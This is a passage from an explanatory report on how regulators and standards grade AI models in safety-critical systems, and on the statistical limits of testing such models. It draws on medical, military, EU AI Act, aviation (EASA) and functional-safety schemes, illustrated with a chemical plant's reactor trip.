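In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a framework for software that has a medical purpose and is not part of a hardware device. An example is a program that analyses brain scans on an ordinary computer. Software that drives a device such as an infusion pump is outside its scope. The framework crosses the patient's condition with the role of the software's information, and the resulting category runs from I, the lowest impact, to IV, the highest:

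| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

In a critical situation, accurate or timely treatment or diagnosis is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration in health. Information used to treat or diagnose leads to an immediate or near-term action. Information used to drive management helps with treatment or diagnosis, or with deciding which patients come first. Information used to inform offers options or background. If a manufacturer intends its software for several situations, the highest resulting category applies.

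The second scale resembles authority but measures how far the information settles the decision, regardless of who acts on it. A program that distinguishes a blocked artery from a bleed in a stroke patient falls into category IV, even though a doctor reads the result and orders the drug. The doctor has little time to get a second opinion, and the drug that treats a blockage can kill a patient with a bleed. In the route map's first table, the same program would be informative or advisory, with a low risk.

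The forum did not intend the categories as legal classes, and each country keeps its own.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes a system as either "high-risk" or not, without using a matrix. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a system can enter the high-risk class by two routes. The first covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under EU laws on goods such as lifts, medical devices and pressure equipment, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The second is a list of uses in Annex III, which includes safety components for managing road traffic and critical digital infrastructure and for supplying water, gas, heating and electricity.

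The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails, regardless of its authority. The Act's preamble gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example, although such a system may only inform the staff of a waterworks. A model that operated the valves by itself would be in the same class.

Authority does enter through an exemption for systems on the Annex III list. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

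- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review;
- it prepares for an assessment.

The provider must document its reasoning, and a system that profiles individuals never qualifies. These conditions suit office work, such as sorting applications, better than they suit running a waterworks.

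The exemption does not apply to the product route. If a manufacturer sold a trip for pressure vessels that needed assessment by an outside body, and a trained model performed part of the trip's safety function, the manufacturer could not avoid the high-risk class by arguing that the model only advised the rest of the trip. Authority still matters within the class, because the Act requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

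The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a weapon that needs a criticality index will not usually need an EU classification.

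### The five roles in two schemes

The military matrix and the route map give different results for the chemical plant's forecasting model. The second column below assumes that the accident is a burst vessel, which is catastrophic.

| Role | Control category and criticality index | Route map: risk by authority | Route map: risk by consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Category 4, index 3 | Low | Low |
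| Recommended setpoint | Category 3, index 2 | Low | Low |
| Setpoint changes within limits | Category 2, index 1 (index 3 if the limits rule out a burst) | Medium | Low |
| Full control of the loop | Category 2, index 1 | Medium | Low, or medium if nobody would notice a wrong forecast |
| Shutdown trip | Category 1, index 1 | Medium | High |

The schemes disagree most about full control of the loop. The military matrix starts from the final accident, and a burst vessel is catastrophic however many safeguards could have prevented it. The independent trip moves the model from control category 1 to 2, but both categories have index 1 in the catastrophic column. The route map starts from the effect on safety functions, and the trip still works if the model loses control of the loop.

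The schemes also give different results if the plant loses that protection. If the engineers later connect the trip to the same forecast, so that one wrong output disables both, the risk by consequence rises to high, while the criticality index stays at 1. For a plant with an independent trip, the route map is the better guide because it distinguishes an error that causes a demand on the trip from an error that defeats it. Its result is only as reliable as the evidence that the trip is independent.

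The display shows the opposite weakness. Index 3 calls for analysis of the requirements and architecture as well as in-depth testing, which is a lot of work for an extra number on a screen. The route map is low risk on both tables, but only while operators treat the forecast as extra information. *MIL-STD-882E* is also unclear about this role, because its category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term it reserves elsewhere for marginal and negligible accidents. Information about a vessel that could kill someone might therefore belong in category 3, which would raise the display to index 2.

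For automatic setpoint changes, the index depends on the limits. If engineers can show that no target between 76 and 84 °C could lead to a burst, the worst credible result may be a spoiled batch costing a few hundred thousand dollars. That accident is marginal, so category 2 gives index 3. The model that only recommends a setpoint, with no limit on what the operator may enter, stays at index 2. A model that acts within enforced limits can therefore need less work than one that advises without such limits.

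The trip's risk by authority is medium if an assessor classes it as limited control, but high if they class it as fully autonomous. In the regulators' chart, the display and the recommended setpoint would be in region one, the automatic setpoint in region two and the trip in region four. Full control of the loop could be in region two, because the trip limits the harm, or in region four, where the regulators place AI-optimised control algorithms.

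Filling in any of these cells requires knowing what the model could do wrong. Mutuel recommends a technique called system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for unsafe actions as well as broken parts. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not take it when needed, takes it when it causes harm, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops too soon. For the coolant valve, an easily missed case is too much cooling, which slows the reaction and lets unreacted feed build up. This feed can react all at once when the vessel warms again. A target of 76 °C might therefore be less safe than it looks, and the index of 3 for limited setpoint changes depends on ruling that out. Mutuel describes the technique as promising but incomplete.

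### Whether matrices rank risks correctly

Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

The military's ordinary risk matrix, which combines severity with probability, can rate one hazard above another that has a larger expected loss. Suppose that "probable" covers chances from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 over the life of the equipment. A hazard that would cost $1.1 million and has a 1 in 90 chance of occurring is critical and probable, so the matrix rates it high. A hazard that would cost $900,000 and has a 1 in 11 chance is marginal and probable, so the matrix rates it serious, one level lower. The expected loss is about $12,000 for the first hazard and $82,000 for the second.

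Cox found that matrices perform worst when more severe accidents are also rarer, as they often are. Suppose a matrix has two rows and two columns, with severity and frequency each measured from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. It rates a hazard low if both values are below 0.5, medium if one is above and high if both are. Suppose also that severity and frequency always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low, and its risk, the product of the two, is 0.14. One with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 is rated medium, but its risk is 0.035. In this case every hazard rated medium has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low, so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

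Defenders of the software criticality matrix can reply that Cox's criticism applies to tables meant to estimate risk. *MIL-STD-882E* states that the matrix "is not an assessment of risk". It sets the amount of work, and the results of that work are used in a separate risk assessment. The regulators' chart has a similar caveat.

This answers the mathematical objection but leaves a practical one, because a programme with limited money will still spend most of it on functions with index 1. If the model controls the loop as well as the ordinary controller did, with the trip as backup, the vessel bursts about once in 2,000 years. The maintenance model described earlier, whose advice leads the loop to lose control once a year, causes a burst about once in 200 years. Its control category is probably 4, since it only supplies information, and its index would then be 3. It therefore carries ten times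 the risk despite its lighter grade. The plant's engineers could have found this by multiplying two numbers they already had, so wherever rates are available they should do the calculation as well as use the matrix.

In the medical framework, each step down in the seriousness of the patient's condition or in the role of the information lowers the category by one, until it reaches I. The two kinds of step therefore have equal weight. In the catastrophic column of the military matrix, moving from control category 1 to 2 does not change the grade. These weightings are judgements, and an assessor who disagrees with them will disagree with the grades.

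### Frequency and benefit

None of the four schemes includes how often the model fails. Adelard left frequency out of its table because a model's likelihood of failing on inputs unlike its training data can be very difficult to estimate and may change with retraining.

The omission can still hide a large difference. If the model lost control of the loop once a week, the trip would face 52 demands a year. If the trip failed once in 200 demands, the vessel would burst about once in four years, yet the model would get the same grade as one that loses control once in ten years. The company can easily count the model's failures, because each one trips the plant, and compare their rate with the rate its safety calculation assumed. This does not help when the model is the trip, because until a demand comes, a trip that would fail looks the same as one that would work.

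The schemes also leave out the model's benefits. The three regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material through fitted gloves. The risk that an AI system damages the cabinet may be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower radiation dose to the workers. In the chemical plant, a model that detected failing pumps early might cut losses of control from one in ten years to one in 25, and bursts from one in 2,000 years to one in 5,000, but its criticality index would be 1 with or without this improvement.

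The grade should leave out benefit, because whether a model makes the plant safer is one of the things the evidence has to establish. If a promised benefit lowered the grade, an optimistic developer would have to provide less evidence for the promise. The benefit can count later, when someone decides whether to accept the remaining risk. UK safety law works this way, since it expects operators to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, and Adelard would allow AI in safety-critical functions only on an argument of that kind.

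### Grading the difficulty of assurance

The difficulty of assurance varies a great deal within one grade. Suppose the engineers could use either a decision tree with five branches, which an inspector can read in a few minutes, or a neural network with a million parameters for the trip. Both have the same authority and consequences, so every scheme puts them in the same cell, although the network would be much harder to assure.

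Adelard considered grading this difficulty but advised against using discrete levels. The difficulty depends on the particular model, on how well people can understand, explain and test it, and on the state of research. A considerable challenge today may not be one in a few years. Adelard does, however, grade risk as low, medium or high.

It seems better to let the grade determine how much assurance a use needs, and to ask separately whether anyone can produce that much for the model in question. There is a reasonable argument for grading difficulty too, because a regulator cannot process hundreds of applications without some classes, and a company deciding whether to start a project needs an answer before a full assessment can give one. But a difficulty level would change whenever researchers found a better way of testing neural networks, while the harm from a burst vessel stayed the same.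 For some uses, nobody can produce enough assurance at present. The three regulators think the consequences of failure may be so high in certain applications that it would be "very challenging" to justify using AI there.

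## How much reliability testing can show

Testing is the obvious way to find out whether a trained model is reliable enough for its role. For the most safety-significant roles, however, no practicable amount of testing is enough. The argument for this has five premises:

- The worse the harm from a failure, and the less other equipment there is to prevent it, the lower the failure rate a role can tolerate.
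- Software has to meet a numerical target wherever the rest of the plant does, and its owner has to demonstrate that it does.
- For a trained model, test results are almost the only evidence available.
- A test without failures shows only that failures are rarer than about three divided by the length of the test.
- For the strictest targets, a test of the necessary length would take centuries or longer.

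In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when engineers treat every other risk numerically. Adelard regards black-box testing (feeding in inputs and checking the outputs) as one of the few ways to examine trained models.

### Three divided by the target

A frozen model always gives the same output for the same input, but it still has a probability of failure because its surroundings determine which inputs arrive. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives the same explanation for ordinary programs, which are also either right or wrong on each input. If a model runs the chemical plant's trip, its probability of failure on demand is the chance that the next demand is one the model gets wrong.

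Suppose a model has a one in 100 chance of failing each demand. Its chance of passing 299 independent tests in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent, and a less reliable model's chance would be lower still. If a model does pass all 299, engineers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than one demand in 100.

If a model fails a proportion p of demands, the probability that it handles n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 0.05 when pn is about 3, so engineers need about 3/p tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the model fails less often than p. For equipment that works continuously and fails at a rate r per hour, the probability of no failure in T hours is e^(−rT), so they need about 3/r hours without a failure.

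| Claim | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Fails at most one demand in 100 | 300 demands |
| Fails at most one demand in 200 (the plant's trip) | 600 demands |
| Fails at most one demand in 10,000 | 30,000 demands |
| Loses control of the loop at most once in ten years | 30 years |
| Fails at most once in a million hours | 3 million hours, or about 340 years |
| Fails at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

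Lowering the confidence level to 90 per cent reduces the testing only a little, because the 3 becomes 2.3. A single failure during the trip's tests raises the requirement from 600 demands to about 950, even if the engineers leave the model unchanged.

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them with the test results. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000, so even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion hours of testing. This method cuts the required testing by a factor of three, but the amount of testing that is practical falls short by a factor of many thousands.

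### Testing the trip

If the plant needs its trip once every ten years, 600 demands would take 6,000 years. The engineers can simulate the demands instead, because they can skip the idle time between them and a computer can run through a coolant pump failure in seconds.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the journal version of the NASA work, shows how much test time depends on how often a system receives inputs. Their target was a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. If testing each input takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second would take 1.14 million years to test, but one that receives a single input a month would take 16 days. They warned that systems with less frequent inputs usually need longer to process each one, and that testers also have to check whether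 each answer was right.

The trip is in the favourable class, and 600 simulated demands might take an afternoon. If the thermometer and valve account for 0.003 of the trip's allowance of 0.005, the model can fail on at most one demand in 500. Showing this takes 1,500 tests, which is still easy. The statistical bound therefore does not rule out a trained model in a SIL 2 trip, provided the simulated demands resemble the real ones.

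### Aircraft and cars

Civil aviation has reason to set a target as strict as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a single system that just meets this target still has about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, and each aircraft has many such systems.

For their stricter target, Butler and Finelli calculated that 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. A single failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate. A test that would seldom reject a good system or accept one ten times worse needs three failures, which would take 342 years.

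Finding and fixing faults does not close the gap either. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini report for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

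For cars, the target usually comes from the safety record of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

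Even safe cars would probably have some fatal crashes over such distances. To estimate their death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to record almost 100 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years at the human death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went into public use. A commercial fleet can cover the miles much faster, but the public bears the risk in the meantime.

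### Why trained models are harder to test

The calculation assumes that the tests contain the same mix of events as real use. Suppose a failing coolant pump causes nine in ten demands on the trip and a contaminated delivery of feed causes the rest, but the simulator reproduces only pump failures. A model that handles every pump failure and misses every contamination would pass all 600 tests and then fail one real demand in ten, 20 times the target. The ordinary trip is much less exposed to this problem because comparing a thermometer reading with 100 °C works whatever caused the heat, whereas a model may have learned the pattern of readings that one particular cause produces.

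Real records are unlikely to fill the gap. If control is lost once in ten years on average, two years of records have less than a one in five chance of containing a loss of control. Adelard suggests that developers may need to make dangerous events more common in the training data than they are in practice. That can help the model learn them, but if the test data has the same mix, the pass rate no longer reflects real use. Developers also often split one data set into training and test portions, so any event missing from the set is missing from both.

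The tests must also be independent. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, includes results for software that tracks pedestrians in video. In individual frames, it missed about 24 per cent of the pedestrians in view. If the misses had been random, hardly any pedestrian would have gone unnoticed for long, but the software lost 22 per cent of them for more than four-fifths of their time on screen. It tended to miss the same people repeatedly, so 1,000 frames of one pedestrian are much closer to one test than to 1,000. Similarly, 600 simulated pump failures that differ only in a little noise in the thermometer readings are not 600 independent demands.

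Each test also needs a known right answer. The chemical plant's simulator can supply it, but for images a person usually has to. At one minute per image, labeling 30,000 images would take 500 hours. Showing that a model misreads no more than one image in a million would take 3 million images and about 25 years of one person's full-time work.

Retraining a model restarts the count of failure-free tests. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even in ordinary software a bad repair can make the program worse by an unlimited amount, so a cautious assessor has to see a long failure-free run after the last change. According to Adelard, presenting the same training data in a different order can produce a significantly different model. If the plant retrains its model every year, it has to repeat the 600 tests every year. That is tolerable in a simulator, but a control model that needs 30 years of operation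 to demonstrate its reliability would never complete them if it were retrained every year.

Using the same model at many sites speeds up testing but makes an undetected fault more serious. If 200 plants use the same trip model and a common supplier changes its feedstock, one gap in the training data could disable all 200 trips in the same week. If the faults were unrelated, the first accident would give the other plants time to react. Adelard doubts that small variations in training would make the copies usefully different, because the effect of these variations is unpredictable and each variant would need its own tests.

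Having several models vote would help only if they failed independently. ONR calculates that a majority vote of five detectors, each right 90 per cent of the time, would be right 99.1 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Models trained on the same plant records would have even more in common than those programs did.

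### Whether a method exists

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that "no method exists" to quantify an AI component's failure probability. They also wrote that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance.

The first statement is too strong if taken literally. Dividing three by the number of successful tests is a method, and it gives an upper limit on the failure rate of any frozen model if the tests represent real use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2023), by Yi Dong and colleagues, describes a more elaborate method, which divides the possible inputs of a classifier into small cells. For each cell, it estimates how often real inputs fall there and what share of them the classifier gets wrong, then multiplies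 the two figures and adds up the results. For images, the number of cells becomes enormous, and it is very hard to estimate how often inputs fall in each one.

A model's complexity matters less to the calculation than the regulators' wording suggests. If the demands are a fair random sample, 600 successes support the same claim for a model with ten parameters as for one with a billion. But with a complex model, engineers cannot reason from tested inputs to untested ones, so they depend entirely on the sample being fair. That is hard to show when nobody knows which features of an input affect the model's output.

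Adelard's 2026 report takes a narrower position that fits the arithmetic better. The report finds it more practical to treat an AI component's failures as random, since it is essentially impossible to identify in advance which inputs cause them. It objects that developers cannot currently demonstrate the reliability people expect of conventional technology. It also warns against using a model's own confidence score as a substitute, because there is little evidence that a model with a score of 99 per cent is right 99 times in 100.

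### Evidence from before the tests

Engineers usually know something before they start testing, such as how they built the model and how similar projects turned out. The 2021 ONR report recommends conservative Bayesian inference, a way of combining such knowledge with test results when the knowledge is too vague for an ordinary Bayesian calculation.

Suppose the assessors are 90 per cent confident, before any tests, that the trip's model fails no more than one demand in 1,000, which is five times better than its target. They cannot say anything more detailed. The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement. Here that puts the whole 90 per cent at exactly one in 1,000 and the other 10 per cent only just above one in 200, where a model that misses the target is most likely to pass the tests. After n successes, the confidence that the model meets its target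 is:

0.9 × 0.999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.995ⁿ)

This reaches 95 per cent after 187 tests instead of about 600. The reduction depends heavily on the assessors' starting belief. If they began with 50 per cent confidence, they would need about 730 tests, more than if they ignored their prior knowledge and used the simple rule. If they were 90 per cent confident only that the model met the target of one in 200, no number of successes would raise their confidence, because the least favourable beliefs would give good and bad models practically the same failure rate.

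Under conservative Bayesian inference, 90 per cent prior confidence that a system is ten times better than required would cut the failure-free testing needed for the aviation target from about 340,000 years to 95,000. The method can therefore shorten testing that was already feasible, but it doesn't make testing feasible for the strictest roles.

The 90 per cent also needs supporting evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, an observer who started with no opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90 per cent. Each earlier product would need its own proof of reliability, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure whether a new project is similar enough to the earlier ones for the calculation to apply. The plant's engineers have no earlier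 trained trips to use as evidence.

### Proofs about small networks

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input in a range, including inputs nobody has tested. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University applied it to 45 small neural networks developed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 units and uses readings such as the other aircraft's distance and speed to recommend a turn or no turn. One property they checked was that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, a particular output stays below a fixed limit.

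Each unit in these networks outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once the verification program fixes which units have positive inputs, the network reduces to linear equations, which the program can solve exactly. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many to try, so the program considers both cases for a unit only when it has to. Katz and colleagues proved some properties for all inputs in the stated range and found inputs that violated others.

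The plant's forecasting model has only four inputs, so it would be a good candidate for formal verification if its network were small. The engineers could try to prove that the model always shuts the reactor down when the vessel is above 95 °C and the coolant flow is below a tenth of normal. A proof would rule out every failure of that kind, which no number of tests could do.

The proof would not show that the trip fails on fewer than one demand in 200. To get that figure, the engineers would also need to know what share of real demands meet the proof's conditions. Some might not, for example if a contaminated feed raises the temperature while the coolant flows normally. Engineers can also prove only the properties that someone has written down, and a trained model has no complete specification to supply them. The ACAS Xu networks were unusual because they replaced a large table of precalculated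 advice, so the designers had a reference for the right behaviour. Later verification tools can handle much larger networks, but they usually prove narrower properties, such as that tiny changes to one particular image do not change the answer.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof about any software concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ. A proof about the trip takes the thermometer reading as given, so it remains valid even if a fouled thermometer reads 80 °C while the vessel overheats.

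### Ordinary software under the same bound

The derivation holds whether people wrote the program or fitted it to data. Both Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, were writing about conventional code, which industry has never statistically proved to meet the strictest targets. The aviation software standard that Littlewood and Strigini quoted set no numerical limit for software errors because the available methods did not give trustworthy figures. It prescribed good development practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar tension in IEC 61508, which highly recommends statistical testing to validate SIL 4 software but also notes that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

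No flight-control program has been tested for a billion hours, so a developer could fairly object if a trained model were rejected solely for lacking that much testing. But with conventional code, an inspector can also trace each requirement to the lines that implement it. Few trained models allow anything similar, although a small decision tree comes close.

Littlewood and Strigini thought that good practice fell far short of providing the assurance needed for conventional software too. As one alternative, they discussed designing the plant so that it does not have to rely so heavily on software. UK nuclear guidelines at the time did this by never assuming that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, a level that 30,000 successful tests could support. If a reactor needed a shutdown function that failed no more than once in a million demands, separate equipment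 would have to provide the remaining factor of 100.

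## What each grade requires of the developer

A grade can require more evidence from the developer, such as a demonstration that the training data cover every condition the plant will meet. It can also restrict the design, for example by forbidding a model to keep learning in service, or exclude the technology regardless of the evidence. Civil aviation's draft guidance for trained models does all three, as does the guidance on AI in functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective functions such as the plant's trip.

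### Aviation's objectives for trained models

Developers of conventional aircraft software write requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it and test the code against it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes machine learning as a poor fit for this process. Aviation standards call for finished documents at the end of each phase, while machine learning developers repeatedly train a model, measure its errors and change the data.

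In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA keeps ordinary requirements for the system as a whole and adds "learning assurance" for the trained part. Learning assurance is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements, works under adverse conditions and performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. The paper lists more than 120 objectives in all.

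Two gradings determine what the developer must do. EASA's level of AI measures authority and runs from 1A to 2B in this paper, while the assurance level measures safety significance. The level of AI determines whether an objective is relevant. Some objectives apply at all four levels, and others only from 1B upwards, from 2A upwards or at 2B alone. The assurance level determines whether the developer must meet an objective "with independence" (someone other than the person who did the work checks it), must simply meet it, or may choose whether to. EASA treats the two gradings as largely independent, so a level 1A system that only displays information can still be safety-critical and face strict checks.

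Every applicant must describe the system and its users in full and assess its safety, security and ethics. The depth of the remaining work depends on the two gradings. A system that uses a camera to guide pilots to a landing, like the one in EASA's use cases, illustrates what the objectives involve.

**Data.** The developer defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model has to work. For a landing camera, this might cover distance, approach angle, light, cloud and runway surface. The developer sets quality requirements for the images, collects images that match the domain and checks their labels. The developer needs three separate sets of images for training, tuning during training and testing the result. If the domain includes snow-covered runways and the images include none, this work should reveal the gap.

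The developer must show that repeating the training gives a comparable model, and that the model stays reliable in adverse conditions. Another objective is to provide generalisation bounds, mathematical limits on how much worse a model can perform on new inputs than on those it has seen. One simple bound applies to a finished model tested on n independent images. With 95 per cent confidence, its true error rate exceeds the measured rate by no more than √(ln 20 ÷ (2n)). With 10,000 images the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so a model that misreads 1 per cent of the test images might misread 2.2 per cent in service.

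Narrowing that margin to one in 100,000 would take about 15 billion images. The formula is loose for very low error rates, but the strictest targets remain impractical even with tighter bounds. Bounds calculated from the training data alone must also account for the model's flexibility, and for large networks they are often too loose to be informative.

After training, engineers often round a model's numbers so that it fits on the aircraft's computer, and they must show that this has not made its behaviour worse.

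**Explanation.** EASA separates explanations for engineers and accident investigators from those for pilots and controllers. Engineers need to know in detail how the model produces its outputs. A pilot needs enough information, early enough, to judge whether a recommendation is appropriate. The system must also indicate its confidence in each output, based on measurements or calculated uncertainty. It must monitor whether its inputs lie within the design domain, so a camera-based landing system trained on daylight images should warn the crew at dusk.

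**Human factors.** Many of these objectives concern systems that share decisions with a person. If a procedure requires someone to validate the system's decision, the system must be able to request a cross-check. Other objectives require it to propose a better plan when it finds one, handle a refusal, and alert a user who is making a poor decision under time pressure. The developer must also assess whether users will lose skills and provide training to prevent this.

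Developers must find most of the methods for meeting the objectives themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use. A literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* found that no single method suffices at all criticality levels. Formal verification, run-time monitoring and restrictions on a system's architecture each cover only some of the objectives.

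### What EASA excludes

For the most significant uses, the concept paper rules out trained models altogether for now. Aviation has several assurance scales, which EASA lines up as follows:

| Aircraft | Air traffic software (SWAL scale) | Air traffic software (AL scale) | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Excluded | Excluded |
| B | No equivalent | 2 | Excluded | Excluded |
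| C | 2 | 3 | Accepted for aircraft only | Excluded |
| No equivalent | 3 | 4 | Accepted | Excluded |
| D | 4 | 5 | Accepted | Accepted |

Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabelled data, so a developer has fewer right answers to check it against. The limit for supervised learning is one step stricter for air traffic software than for aircraft. EASA says it made the exclusions because operational experience is limited and nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. It intends to revisit the exclusions as experience grows.

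These exclusions depend only on safety significance. For example, a trained model that estimates an aircraft's altitude for the pilots' main display is excluded, even though it moves no controls, because a misleading figure could cause a crash.

EASA also does not let developers use a common method of lowering assurance levels on components that contain a trained model. Under the aircraft development standard ARP4754A, if two independent components would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe, a designer can develop both to level B, or one to level A and the other to as low as level C. On a strict reading of EASA's rule, pairing a model with a conventional backup would not bring the model below the limit.

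Even within the permitted levels, EASA may restrict the design. A developer that cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance and explanation may need an extra layer of protection, such as a monitor that hands over to a conventional backup. This is more likely as the system's authority or safety significance rises. The extra layer can make up for those gaps, but not for an incomplete safety, security or ethics assessment. For example, a company would still have to analyse what happens when a landing camera fails, even if the pilots can switch the camera off.

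### From concept paper to rules

The concept paper is not binding, but EASA reported in its AI Roadmap 2.0 that it was applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. These are extra requirements for products that existing rules do not adequately cover.

EASA began turning the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. According to EASA, the notice responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and begins with the aviation domains the Act identifies. It covers level 1 and 2 systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA explains that the proposal classifies systems by their authority, then adjusts the assurance requirements according to safety impact. The proposal also limits criticality at first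 and prohibits learning during operation, but developers can retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process.

120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone website, lists further exclusions: systems whose failure could be catastrophic, AI that combines learning with other techniques in uses with a high safety impact, and AI verification tools whose results no person independently checks. It gives the permitted assurance levels as AL2 to AL6. This is a second-hand account, but if it is accurate and its numbering matches the 2024 paper's, the proposal would allow trained models at level B and exclude them only at level A.

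The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, told Halldale that regulators should not grant AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings with current technology. Level 2 systems would have such authority by definition. Conventional autopilots already have limited authority to move an aircraft's controls, however, so the association's stronger argument is that systems are unsuitable if nobody can trace how they reach a decision.

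On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, the draft that explores level 3. EASA says the draft also covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from stored knowledge). mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters, describes two arrangements for level 3. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent system replaces the human overseer. The question would then be whether the overseeing system is independent and reliable, rather than whether a person can intervene in time.

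According to mefby, the draft also allows a "net safety benefit" to lower the required assurance level by one step. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, could not take the level below a set minimum, and would need approval from a dedicated EASA board. A developer could gather supporting data in "shadow operations", in which the system runs alongside normal operations.

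If a model's benefit counts toward its grade, the developer has less room to exaggerate that benefit when required to measure it in shadow operations before asking for the reduction. But a benefit measured in ordinary conditions is little evidence of how the model will perform in the rare conditions in which it might fail.

By October 2026 the rulemaking was far from complete. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide it into four tasks: a general framework, guidance on complying with it, changes to the rules of the domains the AI Act identifies, and changes for other domains such as aerodromes. They list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to connect the framework to each domain's rules. EASA's list of its recent work for a conference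 in September 2026 included the first notice but not the second.

An industry standard should eventually supply some of the missing methods. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States have a joint working group on a standard process for developing aeronautical products that contain AI, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. In 2024 EASA described the work as under way and planned to use it when setting out how applicants can comply. Without an agreed standard, each applicant has to persuade EASA that its chosen methods meet the objectives.

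### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report by the two main international standards organisations, has a more compact scheme for functional safety. Its text appears unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The scheme combines a "usage level", which describes where the AI is relative to a safety function, with a class for the technology. The examples below come from the chemical plant.

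| Usage level | Where the AI technology is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where automatic decisions are possible | A model decides when to shut the reactor down |
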